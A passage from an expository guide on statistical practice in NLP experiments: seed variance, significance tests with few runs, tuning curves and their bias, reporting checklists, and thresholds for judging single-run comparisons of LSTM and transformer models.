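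Five runs of each version cannot settle which is better, and the comparison depends on the measure. CSP-Vanilla has the higher mean by 2.6 points, but CSP-Fast has the higher median by 2.8 points. CSP-Vanilla wins on three of the five seeds, but in only 12 of the 25 pairings of its runs with CSP-Fast's. Its $\varepsilon$ of 0.11 seems to favour it clearly, but that value depends heavily on the one perfect run, which about a third of bootstrap resamples would leave out.

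The choice of test changes the conclusion when comparing CSP-Vanilla with Mamba. Every CSP-Vanilla run beat every Mamba run, and the Mann–Whitney test gives p = 0.008. Welch's t-test gives p = 0.09, because CSP-Vanilla's best run, a perfect one, raises the standard deviation as well as the mean. Without that run, the t-test's p-value would fall to about 0.02, so one unusually good result makes the evidence for CSP-Vanilla look weaker.

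For scores like these, the share of runs in each cluster and the typical score within it are more informative than a mean and standard deviation. Estimating the share precisely takes many runs: one perfect run in five gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 72% for the true success rate. To compare two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the sample-size formula uses $p_1(1-p_1)$ and $p_2(1-p_2)$ as the variances. Distinguishing a success rate of 20% from one of 50% takes about 36 runs of each design.

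### What three seeds can establish

Three seeds are enough to detect a very large effect. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, trained each network three times. The networks compress the outline of an inkjet droplet into a few numbers and rebuild the outline from them. The researchers added a training term that keeps similar shapes close together in the compressed form, then measured how well groups of compressed outlines matched groups of the original shapes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the score rose from 0.063 to 0.781, with standard deviations of 0.059 and 0.049.

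That difference is 13.2 pooled standard deviations, so a lucky seed is not a plausible explanation. Even so, a two-sided Mann–Whitney test would give p = 0.10, the lowest p-value possible with three runs per model, because only 2 of the 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three separate the groups completely.

Hashemi and colleagues call a difference significant only if it exceeds two pooled standard deviations. With three runs per model, a difference of two pooled standard deviations gives p = 0.07 in a t-test, and the usual 5% level would require 2.27. They also compute the standard deviation with $n-1$ in the denominator instead of $n$, which makes it 1.22 times as large for three runs. Papers with the same seed variance can therefore report different values if they use different formulas.

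A null result from three seeds is weak evidence against small effects. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that it can rule out a large effect but not every effect. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a t-test with three runs per model has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap is about three standard deviations. For the name taggers, this is about 0.65 F1 points, nearly four times the gap between their medians. Three seeds can also miss a rare cluster of scores. If one run in five falls in such a cluster, three runs will all fall outside it about half the time, and it takes 14 runs to reduce that risk below 5%.

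## Reporting scores across settings and tuning budgets

Repeated runs of one tuned configuration measure how much its score varies with the seed. Their mean and standard deviation do not show how many configurations the researcher tried before choosing it, or how much the score falls when a setting changes. Someone who plans to train the network on another language needs to know both, because the best settings will probably be different. Melis and colleagues ask that publications identify models that perform well only in narrow ranges of settings.

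A conclusion drawn from one hyperparameter setting may not hold at another. *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics* (Ning, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated three earlier studies of the linguistic abilities of language models while varying the hyperparameters within a practical range. Modest changes altered some of the studies' conclusions and even reversed the ranking of models.

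A researcher can report results for more than one configuration by comparing two options under many shared settings, or by estimating the best score that a given amount of tuning would produce.

### Training both options under the same settings

Reimers and Gurevych compared two output layers for bidirectional LSTM taggers, the conditional random field (CRF) that both 2016 name taggers used and a Softmax layer, which chooses each word's label separately instead of scoring the whole sequence. As in their tests of other settings, they trained each random configuration $i$ once with each option, which gave a test score $S_i$ with Softmax and $C_i$ with the CRF. They reported the share of configurations where $C_i > S_i$ and the median of $C_i - S_i$.

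| Task | Configurations | CRF better | Median gain from the CRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (accuracy) | 111 | 81.1% | 0.20 |
| Chunking (F1) | 229 | 95.2% | 0.38 |
| Named entities (F1) | 232 | 90.5% | 0.66 |
| Entities, including generic (F1) | 210 | 86.7% | 0.84 |
| Events (F1) | 202 | 38.1% | −0.15 |

The CRF did worse than softmax only on event detection. An event is often a single word, so neighbouring labels carry almost no information about each other for the CRF to use. Softmax's lead is small but probably real, since two equally good layers would produce a split at least as uneven as 125 to 77 only about once in a thousand times.

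The share of wins and the median gain are best read together. A model with a tiny advantage would win every pair if training had no noise, and one with a large advantage can lose some pairs by chance. For named entities, suppose that the CRF's true advantage is 0.66 points in every configuration and that each score has seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.40, the value estimated earlier for this task. The CRF would then win about 88% of pairs, close to the 90.5% observed. The 22 configurations where Softmax won are therefore not evidence that Softmax suits those settings. Testing that would require several seeds for each of them.

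The same runs also show how much each option's score depends on the other settings. Across the named-entity configurations, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.60 points with the CRF and 0.82 with Softmax (p < 0.001). Part of this difference comes from depth, because adding LSTM layers helped Softmax a good deal and the CRF much less. The CRF's advantage over Softmax would therefore look larger in a study of only one-layer networks than in a study of three-layer networks.

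Pairing can also isolate one component of a system. Reimers and Gurevych used it to compare the character components of the two 2016 taggers. They trained 217 configurations for named entity recognition with the convolutional network, with the LSTM, and with neither. The convolutional network and the LSTM each gave the best score in 36.4% of configurations, with a median difference of 0.01 points. Using neither was best in the remaining 27.2%.

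As with any comparison over randomly drawn settings, these figures depend on the ranges sampled and may not hold once both options are tuned.

### The expected best score after n trials

Most papers report the best model's score without saying how many models were tried. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, object that such a score has no fixed meaning because it depends on the number of runs. They propose stating a number of runs, $n$, and reporting the expected best score among $n$ runs, estimated from a larger number of runs.

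*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to hyperparameter search and plotted the expected best validation score against $n$. This plot, called a tuning curve, needs no extra training because it reuses trials from a search the researcher has to run anyway.

The derivation assumes random search, which draws every configuration independently. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that one trial scores at most $v$. The best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ only if all $n$ of them are, so

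$$P(\text{best of } n \le v) = F(v)^n.$$

A researcher who has run $B$ trials can estimate $F$ from them. Sort the scores from worst to best, $v_{(1)} \le \ldots \le v_{(B)}$. A share $j/B$ of the trials scored at most $v_{(j)}$, so the best of $n$ trials equals $v_{(j)}$ with estimated probability $(j/B)^n - ((j-1)/B)^n$. The expected best is the average of the scores with these probabilities as weights:

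$$\hat V_n = \sum_{j=1}^{B} v_{(j)} \left[\left(\frac{j}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{j-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

Code that follows *Show Your Work* as printed will estimate $F$ by averaging over $n$ trials instead of all $B$. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) restates the derivation because of inaccuracies in the original.

The formula does not apply to a search that bases new trials on earlier results, such as the tuner Melis and colleagues used, because its trials are not independent.

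### When the winner depends on the budget

*Show Your Work* gives several cases where a researcher with more or less computing time would have picked a different model. One compared logistic regression (a linear classifier) with a convolutional network on sorting sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Each model had 50 random trials. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the convolutional network did for larger budgets. The best validation accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the convolutional network.

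Comparing models by number of tuning trials favors the slower model because it ignores how long each trial takes. One run of the convolutional network took 39 seconds on a GPU, while one run of logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on a CPU. If the budget were measured in time, logistic regression would stay ahead for longer.

Another comparison measured the budget in time. It tested three ways of feeding words to a classifier: GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors; ELMo, a pretrained LSTM language model whose vectors depend on the surrounding words, with its weights frozen; and ELMo with its weights trained further on the task. GloVe was best for budgets under two hours, frozen ELMo for budgets between about six hours and a day, and further-trained ELMo for budgets such as ten days. An earlier paper had recommended freezing ELMo, but this was best only for the middle range of budgets.

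Tuning curves can also give a rough idea of how much tuning went into a published score. On SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the expected score reached the published one after two trials for a baseline that counts shared words, but only after 20 for DGEM, the original paper's best model. With more trials, all four models clearly beat their published scores, and which one scored best depended on the tuning budget. For BiDAF, a question-answering network, matching the published score took 55 trials, or 18 days on a GPU. These estimates depend on the search ranges, which Dodge's team had to choose because the original papers did not report them.

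A comparison between models with unequal tuning budgets can still show that the model with the smaller budget is better, since tuning it further would not reverse the result. If the model with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the model, the budget or both. Melis and colleagues tuned their LSTM for about 1,500 trials, so a new design tuned for fewer trials can be shown to be better than that LSTM, but not worse.

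Even when every model gets the same number of tuning trials, the choice of search ranges can bias the comparison. Researchers know good ranges for a familiar design but must search more widely for a new one, which makes the familiar design look easier to tune.

### The bias in the estimate, and whether to remove it

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that $\hat V_n$ is too low on average whenever $n$ is greater than 1 and the scores vary. The formula treats the $n$ trials as draws with replacement from the $B$ observed trials, so the same trial can be drawn more than once. Drawing 25 times from 25 trials gives only about 16 different trials on average, which makes the estimate for a budget of 25 too low.

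Their correction draws without replacement. There are $\binom{B}{n}$ ways to choose $n$ different trials, and $v_{(j)}$ is the best in $\binom{j-1}{n-1}$ of them, because the other $n-1$ must come from the $j-1$ trials ranked below it. This gives

$$\hat U_n = \sum_{j=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, v_{(j)}.$$

Suppose five trials score 88, 89, 90, 90.5 and 91, and the question is what two trials would find. The original weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, which give 90.30. The unbiased weights are 0, 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and 4/10, which give 90.45. The lowest score gets no weight because it cannot be the better of two different trials. Other budgets give:

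| Trials, $n$ | Original estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.70 | 89.70 |
| 2 | 90.30 | 90.45 |
| 3 | 90.56 | 90.75 |
| 4 | 90.70 | 90.90 |
| 5 | 90.79 | 91.00 |

To see whether the bias matters, Tang and colleagues simulated searches from smoothed versions of real results, so they knew the true curves. In one comparison, a multilayer perceptron (a simple network without memory) and an LSTM sorted Reuters news articles by topic. The LSTM was harder to tune but better after enough trials. With samples of 25 trials, the original estimate wrongly put the perceptron ahead, on average, for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. The underestimation is larger for a model whose score is still rising with each extra trial, as the LSTM's was.

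They also tested bootstrap confidence intervals, which resample the observed trials. With 50 trials, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it only about 70% of the time by $n = 20$. No resample can include a score better than the best one observed, so the bootstrap cannot account for an unseen trial that scores higher.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that an unbiased estimate can be further from the truth than a biased one if it varies more from one search to the next. They simulated searches of 30 trials and compared both estimators with a new, more biased one. The unbiased estimator varied most, and the original had the lowest mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance. They then took 100 real trials each of a convolutional network and a simpler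 linear model. The convolutional network was better at every budget, but in repeated samples of 15 to 30 trials, the unbiased estimator picked the linear model more often than the other two estimators did. They recommend the original estimator.

That last experiment set $n$ equal to $B$, where the unbiased estimate is the best score observed. It shows that comparing the best scores of two searches is unreliable, which was the original reason for drawing tuning curves. It is less informative about smaller $n$, where the two estimates are close.

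*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) revisits the Reuters data and finds that the choice of estimator matters less than chance variation in the search. In one sample of 25 trials per model, the LSTM overtook the perceptron after 20 trials with the original estimator and after 13 with the unbiased one. In another sample, the LSTM never overtook the perceptron with either estimator.

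### How many trials a tuning curve needs

Lourie and colleagues replaced the bootstrap with confidence bands that do have the stated coverage. They used the ranks of the observed scores to bound $F$, then raised those bounds to the power $n$. The confidence level applies to the entire curve, not just to each point separately. On the Reuters samples, even 50% bands showed that 25 trials were too few to settle the question.

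An 80% band needs about $6.25n$ trials to cover budgets up to $n$. At larger budgets, the band has no useful upper limit. This requirement depends only on ranks, so it should apply to other models too. The 50 trials in the film-review comparison would then support the curves only up to a budget of eight, just below the budget where they cross.

They also recommend the median of the best score over its mean, because a researcher usually runs one search and has an even chance of doing better or worse than the median. The estimated median is the lowest $v_{(j)}$ for which $(j/B)^n$ is at least 0.5, which is 90.5 in the example with five scores and two trials.

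For perplexity, where lower is better, the best of $n$ trials is the minimum. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, give its distribution as

$$P(\text{best of } n \le v) = 1 - (1 - F(v))^n.$$

The same weights work for perplexities if they are sorted from highest to lowest. Perplexities of 62, 61, 60, 59.5 and 59 give 59.70 by the original estimate and 59.55 by the unbiased one. The original estimate is again pessimistic, which here means too high. The median is especially useful for perplexity because perplexity has no upper limit, so a few diverged trials can greatly inflate the mean. Unlike the mean, the median also gives the same answer whether the researcher works with the loss or with its exponential.

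With few trials, assuming a shape for the tuning curve can make the estimate more precise. Lourie and colleagues (2025) found that, near the best settings, the loss is roughly a quadratic function of the hyperparameters plus normally distributed seed noise. They fitted the resulting distribution to 48 trials and predicted how a longer search would progress, with much narrower confidence bands than the rank-based method gives. They tested this on two transformers and an image network, so how well it fits LSTMs is unknown.

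To measure seed noise, they retrained image-network configurations of different quality 128 times each. The variance across seeds was larger for poor configurations and levelled off to a constant near the best ones. This supports the earlier suspicion that LSTM taggers with randomly drawn settings vary more than tuned ones because many of those settings are poor.

### From validation scores to test scores

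Like any score used for selection, a tuning curve made from validation scores tends to overestimate performance on new data. *When to Call an LLM* (2026) gives an example from emotion recognition in conversations. On three datasets, the best trial's validation score suggested gains of 3 to 4 F1 points over the untuned baseline. After retraining, the gains on the test set were between 0.17 and 0.78 points. The search scored each trial on a single held-out split, which may have been easier than the test set, and this could explain some of the gap.

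Bajgar and colleagues estimate the test score expected from tuning by ranking the trials by validation score and applying the weights to their test scores. If the five trials above, from lowest to highest validation score, have test scores of 88, 89.5, 89, 90 and 89.5, the unbiased weights for $n = 2$ give 89.55. This is only 0.35 points above the average test score of 89.20, whereas the gain from one trial to two on the validation set was 0.75 points. Because the calculation uses the test score of every trial, the researcher should do it only once, after all choices are final.

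Settings must also be selected on the same data for every model. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text models and selected settings on either the validation set or the test set. Selecting on the test set inflated scores significantly, though often by less than other sources of noise. The rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the same set. But comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data is unfair, and readers can detect this only if both papers state which set they used for tuning.

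### What checklists ask and what authors report

*Show Your Work* also included a checklist for reporting experiments. It examined 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a major language-processing conference, and found that none reported every item on the checklist.

| Item | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Division into training, validation and test data | 92% |
| Best hyperparameter values | 74% |
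| Code | 30% |
| Validation score | 24% |
| Hardware | 18% |
| Running time | 14% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Distribution of scores | 10% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Search ranges | 8% |

Most papers therefore gave the settings that won, but few gave enough information to judge how hard those settings were to find.

The checklist became one of the models for the form that authors now complete for ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main language-processing conferences. On the current form, authors are asked to report the number of parameters, the hardware and the total computing budget, including experiments left out of the paper. They are also asked how they searched for hyperparameters, which data they used to choose them, and what the best values were. For results, they are asked to give error bars or similar statistics and to state clearly whether a score is a single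 run, an average or a maximum. The guidance suggests expected validation performance as one option. Authors are not specifically asked for the search ranges, the number of trials or failed runs.

Authors may answer "no" if they explain why, but the organisers can reject a paper without review if it systematically omits both explanations and references to the relevant sections. Since EMNLP 2025, accepted papers have included the completed checklists as appendices, as ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced.

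Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 of these papers. In the main conference track, authors said "yes" more often to questions about reproducibility than to those about ethics and social impact. Of 2,074 "no" answers that required an explanation, 44.9% had an explanation of ten words or fewer, or none at all. The experiments section had the smallest share of such answers. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track forms, authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depended on it.

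Word counts are a crude measure, since a short explanation can be adequate. A "yes" does not prove good reporting either, because the section an author cites sometimes does not answer the question. The 2018 figures came from reading papers and the 2025 figures mostly from authors' own answers, so we cannot compare them to measure how much reporting has improved.

### A model report

The table below uses invented numbers to show one way to report a comparison of two LSTM taggers. The researcher tuned each tagger with 60 trials of random search, then retrained its best configuration with ten new seeds.

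| | Tagger A | Tagger B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Trials, of which failed | 60, 7 | 60, 1 |
| Middle half of validation F1 in the search | 86.0 to 92.4 | 91.2 to 93.2 |
| Expected best validation F1 after 3 trials | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| Expected best validation F1 after 9 trials | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Validation F1 of the chosen trial | 94.6 | 94.2 |
| Final runs, of which failed | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
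| Validation F1, mean of final runs | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| Test F1, mean (standard deviation) | 90.73 (0.24) | 90.46 (0.26) |
| Every test F1 | 90.3, 90.5, 90.6, 90.6, 90.7, 90.8, 90.8, 90.9, 91.0, 91.1 | 90.0, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4, 90.4, 90.5, 90.6, 90.6, 90.7, 90.9 |
| Time per run | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Total computing time | 47 hours | 29 hours |

Tagger A scores 0.27 points higher than Tagger B on average, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.50 from Welch's method. If every run of A is paired with every run of B, A scores higher in 78% of the pairs, counting ties as half. But B is the better choice for someone who can run only three trials, and far fewer of its trials fail. A table with only the two means would not show these advantages of B.

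The text or an appendix should state:

- how many final runs each model had, which seeds they used, and what changed between them (initial weights, data order, dropout, data split);
- the range and scale of every hyperparameter in the search, and the values of those held fixed;
- the number of trials per model, the search method, and any tuning by hand beforehand;
- the selection rule, including the data and score used and whether the choice rested on one run or an average;
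- whether each reported score is a single run, a mean, a median or the best of a stated number;
- the validation and test score of every final run, and the validation score of every trial;
- the number of failed runs, the definition of failure, and whether the averages include them;
- the hardware, software versions, time per run and total computing time, including the search.

Researchers should decide what counts as a failed run before looking at any test scores. Otherwise they might drop a run just because its score is disappointing.

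## Judging a result when only one run exists

Most papers report one result per model, and an author whose network takes weeks to train may have only one run. A reader can still estimate how large a gap between two models chance would produce if someone has measured how much a similar model's results vary across runs.

### A check for readers

1. Find a standard deviation for each model, measured over repeated runs of a comparable network on the same dataset with the same metric. Replication studies and the appendices of rival papers are good places to look.
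2. Compute the gap that two equally good models would exceed in only 5% of single-run comparisons:

$$\text{threshold} = 1.96\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

3. Compare the reported gap with the threshold.
4. Ask whether the authors tuned both models alike. Chance is all that the first three steps deal with. A baseline with settings copied from another dataset can lose by far more than the threshold.

If only one standard deviation $s$ is available, a reader can use it for both models, and the threshold becomes $2.77s$. Melis and colleagues measured a variation of about 0.4 on the Penn Treebank, so the threshold there is a perplexity gap of 1.1, close to their own rule of 1.0.

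The factor of 2.77 assumes that $s$ is accurate. A standard deviation estimated from a handful of runs may be far too small, and the t-distribution gives a larger factor to account for this.

| Runs behind the standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 $s$ |
| 5 | 3.9 $s$ |
| 10 | 3.2 $s$ |
| 30 | 2.9 $s$ |

### The check applied to the two taggers

Ma and Hovy's published lead over Lample's system was 0.27 F1 points. The re-runs by Reimers and Gurevych supply standard deviations of 0.241 and 0.176 points, so the threshold is

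$$1.96\sqrt{0.241^2+0.176^2} = 0.58 \text{ points.}$$

The lead is less than half of that. Two equally good systems with these spreads would differ by at least 0.27 points in about 37% of single-run comparisons. Under the fourth step, the comparison is also doubtful because the two teams used different settings.

A real improvement can fail the check. If Ma and Hovy's system were truly 0.27 points better, a single-run comparison would exceed the threshold only about 15% of the time. The true gap would have to be about 0.84 points for an 80% chance of exceeding it. The 2016 scores therefore don't establish which system is better, but the re-runs favoured Lample's.

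None of the 86 re-runs of Ma and Hovy's system reached the published 91.21, which could be due to luck or to a difference in the code. If the published score came from one more run with the same distribution of scores, it would have had a 1 in 87 chance of being the highest. If it were the best test score of five such runs, the chance would be 5 in 91. Readers of the original papers could not have made this check without the re-runs.

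We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, and none of them implies dishonesty. Selecting a run by its validation score, for example, is legitimate, and reporting one score was normal at the time. But the evidence does show that 91.21 is a poor estimate of the score someone else would get by running the released code.

### When a borrowed spread misleads

The threshold can be wrong by a factor of two or more if the spread comes from a different task. The 95th percentiles from Reimers and Gurevych's paired runs can be used directly as thresholds: 0.50 F1 points for chunking, 1.08 for named entities and 2.10 for entities including generic ones. A lead of 0.8 points would exceed the threshold for chunking but not for the other two tasks.

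A spread measured on the right task may still not suit the result being judged. For named entities, the threshold is 1.08 points with random configurations and 0.58 with the two published taggers. A reader who finds several thresholds can test the result against the lowest and the highest. Ma and Hovy's lead is smaller than both, so the choice does not matter here.

Using the spread in one metric to estimate the spread in another is even riskier. Kuncoro's ten LSTMs barely differed in perplexity but varied widely in accuracy on some grammatical constructions, so the spread in perplexity would have been no guide to the spread in accuracy.

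The spread of results also depends on the sizes of the training and test sets. The spread among the part-of-speech taggers that Reimers and Gurevych trained on 500 sentences can't be used to estimate the spread among those trained on the full set of over 38,000. For networks of nearly equal quality, Jordan's formula implies that a test set a tenth as large roughly triples the standard deviation.

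The threshold also depends on the length of training. For Jordan's image networks, it would be 1.55 points after 4 epochs and 0.42 after 64. In language models, the differences between seeds do not shrink steadily. Fehlauer and colleagues observed seeds diverging sharply between steps 256 and 2,000 of training.

### Repeating only a smaller model

Researchers who cannot repeat their main experiment can often repeat part of it. In *Word Sense Disambiguation with LSTM*, Le, Postma and Urbani (2017) reproduced a system that identifies which meaning a word has in a sentence. Their largest LSTM had 2,048 units and about a billion weights, and was still training after about four and a half months. They retrained only smaller versions with different seeds. Each version learned word meanings from either SemCor, a collection of about 240,000 labelled words, or OMSTI, a collection with a million automatic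 labels.

| Units | Labelled data | Mean F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | SemCor | 55.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | OMSTI | 60.4 | 0.5 |
| 256 | SemCor | 63.6 | 0.5 |
| 256 | OMSTI | 64.0 | 0.3 |

Le and colleagues concluded that the variation did not affect their findings. If the largest LSTM varied as much as the one with 256 units, the threshold would be 1.4 points with SemCor and 0.8 with OMSTI. With SemCor, the largest LSTM scored 66.6 against the original system's 67.0, a gap of 0.4 points, which is well below the threshold. With OMSTI, it scored 65.5 against 67.3, a gap of 1.8 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Both thresholds may be too low, because the paper does not state how many seeds were used to calculate the standard deviations.

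The small models did not reliably show which labelled data worked better at full size. OMSTI led by 4.5 points with 100 units and by 0.4 with 256, but SemCor led by 1.1 with 2,048. Repeating a small model can give a rough estimate of the noise, but it cannot confirm a ranking at full size.

### Repeating one scale

When a study covers several model sizes, researchers can repeat the runs for every design at just one size. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) does this for a transformer that keeps its memory of the text separate from its prediction of the next word. The paper compares it with a standard transformer and two control designs at five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion weights. The main results come from single runs on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper also reports runs with three seeds for each design at 131 million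 weights, trained on 10 billion tokens.

The new design's loss was 0.0495 nats lower than the standard design's, and 0.0153 and 0.0161 nats lower than those of the two controls. All three differences were significant at p < 0.005 in a one-sided Welch test. With only three runs, the 95% interval for an average extends 4.30 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 when the standard deviation is known. The differences were still clear because the losses varied little between runs. The reported t-values imply a standard deviation of about 0.003 nats.

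That spread gives a threshold for judging the single runs at the other sizes, which is about 0.011 nats after allowing for the small number of seeds. The new design's lead exceeds this threshold in every comparison but one. At 53 million weights, it was only 0.008 nats ahead of the control that stores twice as much memory. The threshold assumes that the spread stays the same in a network 13 times larger with twice the training data, which Monea and colleagues did not test.

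They also used the three seeds to show that the two control designs were equally good, by testing that the gap between them was smaller than 0.01 nats in either direction (p = 0.003). Failing to find a difference would not have been enough, because three runs are too few to detect most small differences. An author can claim that two designs are equally good whenever the runs vary little compared with the smallest gap that would matter.

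### Repeating the comparison that matters most

Another option is to use the extra runs to repeat the result that the conclusion depends on. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba et al., 2026) studied transformers that train briefly on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. Earlier researchers had argued that the brackets teach a model something about grammar.

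Most of the experiments were single runs. For a model with 3 billion weights trained on one mixture of text, Yamaguchi and colleagues added two seeds with the brackets and two without. These four runs took roughly 4,700 GPU-hours, at about 1,140 each. The table shows the effect of the bracket training on the average of ten benchmarks, on the minimal-pair grammar test BLiMP, and on the loss when repeating a list of nouns, where lower is better. The intervals use the factor of 4.30.

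| Effect on | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average, points | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 | 1.8 (1.5 to 2.1) |
| BLiMP, points | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Loss in repeating a list | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 | −0.033 (−0.14 to 0.08) |

The benchmark gain is reliable for this configuration, since two new seeds gave nearly the same gain as the first. The configuration was chosen partly because it showed the largest gain at this size, which could have inflated the first seed's result. The effect on grammar changed sign with the seed, so a single run could have shown either an improvement or a decline.

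The third row fits poorly with the paper's explanation that the brackets teach a model to retrieve information from earlier in a text, because retrieval got slightly worse with one of the three seeds. The paper relies instead on the consistency of the effect across 12 single-run comparisons, one for each combination of three model sizes and four text mixtures. Retrieval improved in all 12, the benchmark average in 11 and BLiMP in 9. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, splits at least that uneven would have probabilities of 0.0005, 0.006 and 0.15. The comparisons share training data, so they are not fully independent, but an author who already has a grid of single runs can make this check without training more models.

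Saved checkpoints allow another check without further training. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored each model at six points in the second half of training. The effect on BLiMP at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign to the six-checkpoint average in 6 of the 12 comparisons, while the effect on the benchmark average never changed sign. A sign that flips within a run is a good reason to doubt an effect, but a steady sign is weaker evidence that the effect is real. With the first seed, the improvement in retrieval was three times its standard deviation across checkpoints, yet it disappeared with the second seed. Checkpoints of one run share their initial weights and data order, so the variation among them cannot replace a second seed.

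### Whether a small model's spread predicts a large one's

Small-scale repeats are most useful if the spread stays the same or shrinks as networks grow. The best public evidence on this comes from transformers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 training runs of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs, both at the largest size, were more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. They were also the only two whose training loss suddenly spiked.

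None of the 40 runs of the smaller models failed, but two of the ten runs of the largest model did. This is weak evidence that larger models fail more often, because two failures placed at random among the 50 runs would both land in the largest size about 4% of the time. Still, someone who had repeated only the smaller models would not have seen any failures.

Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that larger models converge faster late in training is more encouraging. They used five of these ten seeds at each size, and the effect appeared even though one of the five runs at the largest size was an outlier. However, benchmark scores do not necessarily grow more alike when predictions do. Together, the two studies are compatible with larger models that usually agree better but occasionally fail badly.

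Van der Wal and colleagues describe small models as strongly indicative of large ones in their average course of training. Measures of what the networks had learned about language rose and fell together across model sizes, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. But two sizes can follow the same average course and still differ greatly in how much individual runs vary around it.

They also tried to predict which of the largest models would do badly. They summarised the weights at each checkpoint, sorted the checkpoints into five stages using a statistical model fitted to a smaller size, and related the time spent in each stage to final accuracy. Stages from the models with 31, 70 and 160 million weights explained at least 96% of the variance in the largest models' accuracy, while stages from the smallest model explained 18%. With ten runs, a regression this flexible would explain about 44% of the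 variance in pure noise, so the 18% is not evidence of prediction. The successful versions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too many to save much computing time, and they needed the large runs themselves.

None of these figures transfers directly to LSTMs, and the LSTM evidence is thin. In Le and colleagues' study, the spread was smaller with 256 units than with 100. In Kuncoro's, it was slightly larger for the full models than for the smaller ones on one difficult construction, though ten runs of each are too few to confirm this. An author who trains a small LSTM several times can report its spread as a rough guide to the large model's ordinary variation, but not as a limit on how badly a run can go. Plotting the training loss of the single large run takes little effort, and a spike like those in the two outliers would be a reason to train the model again.
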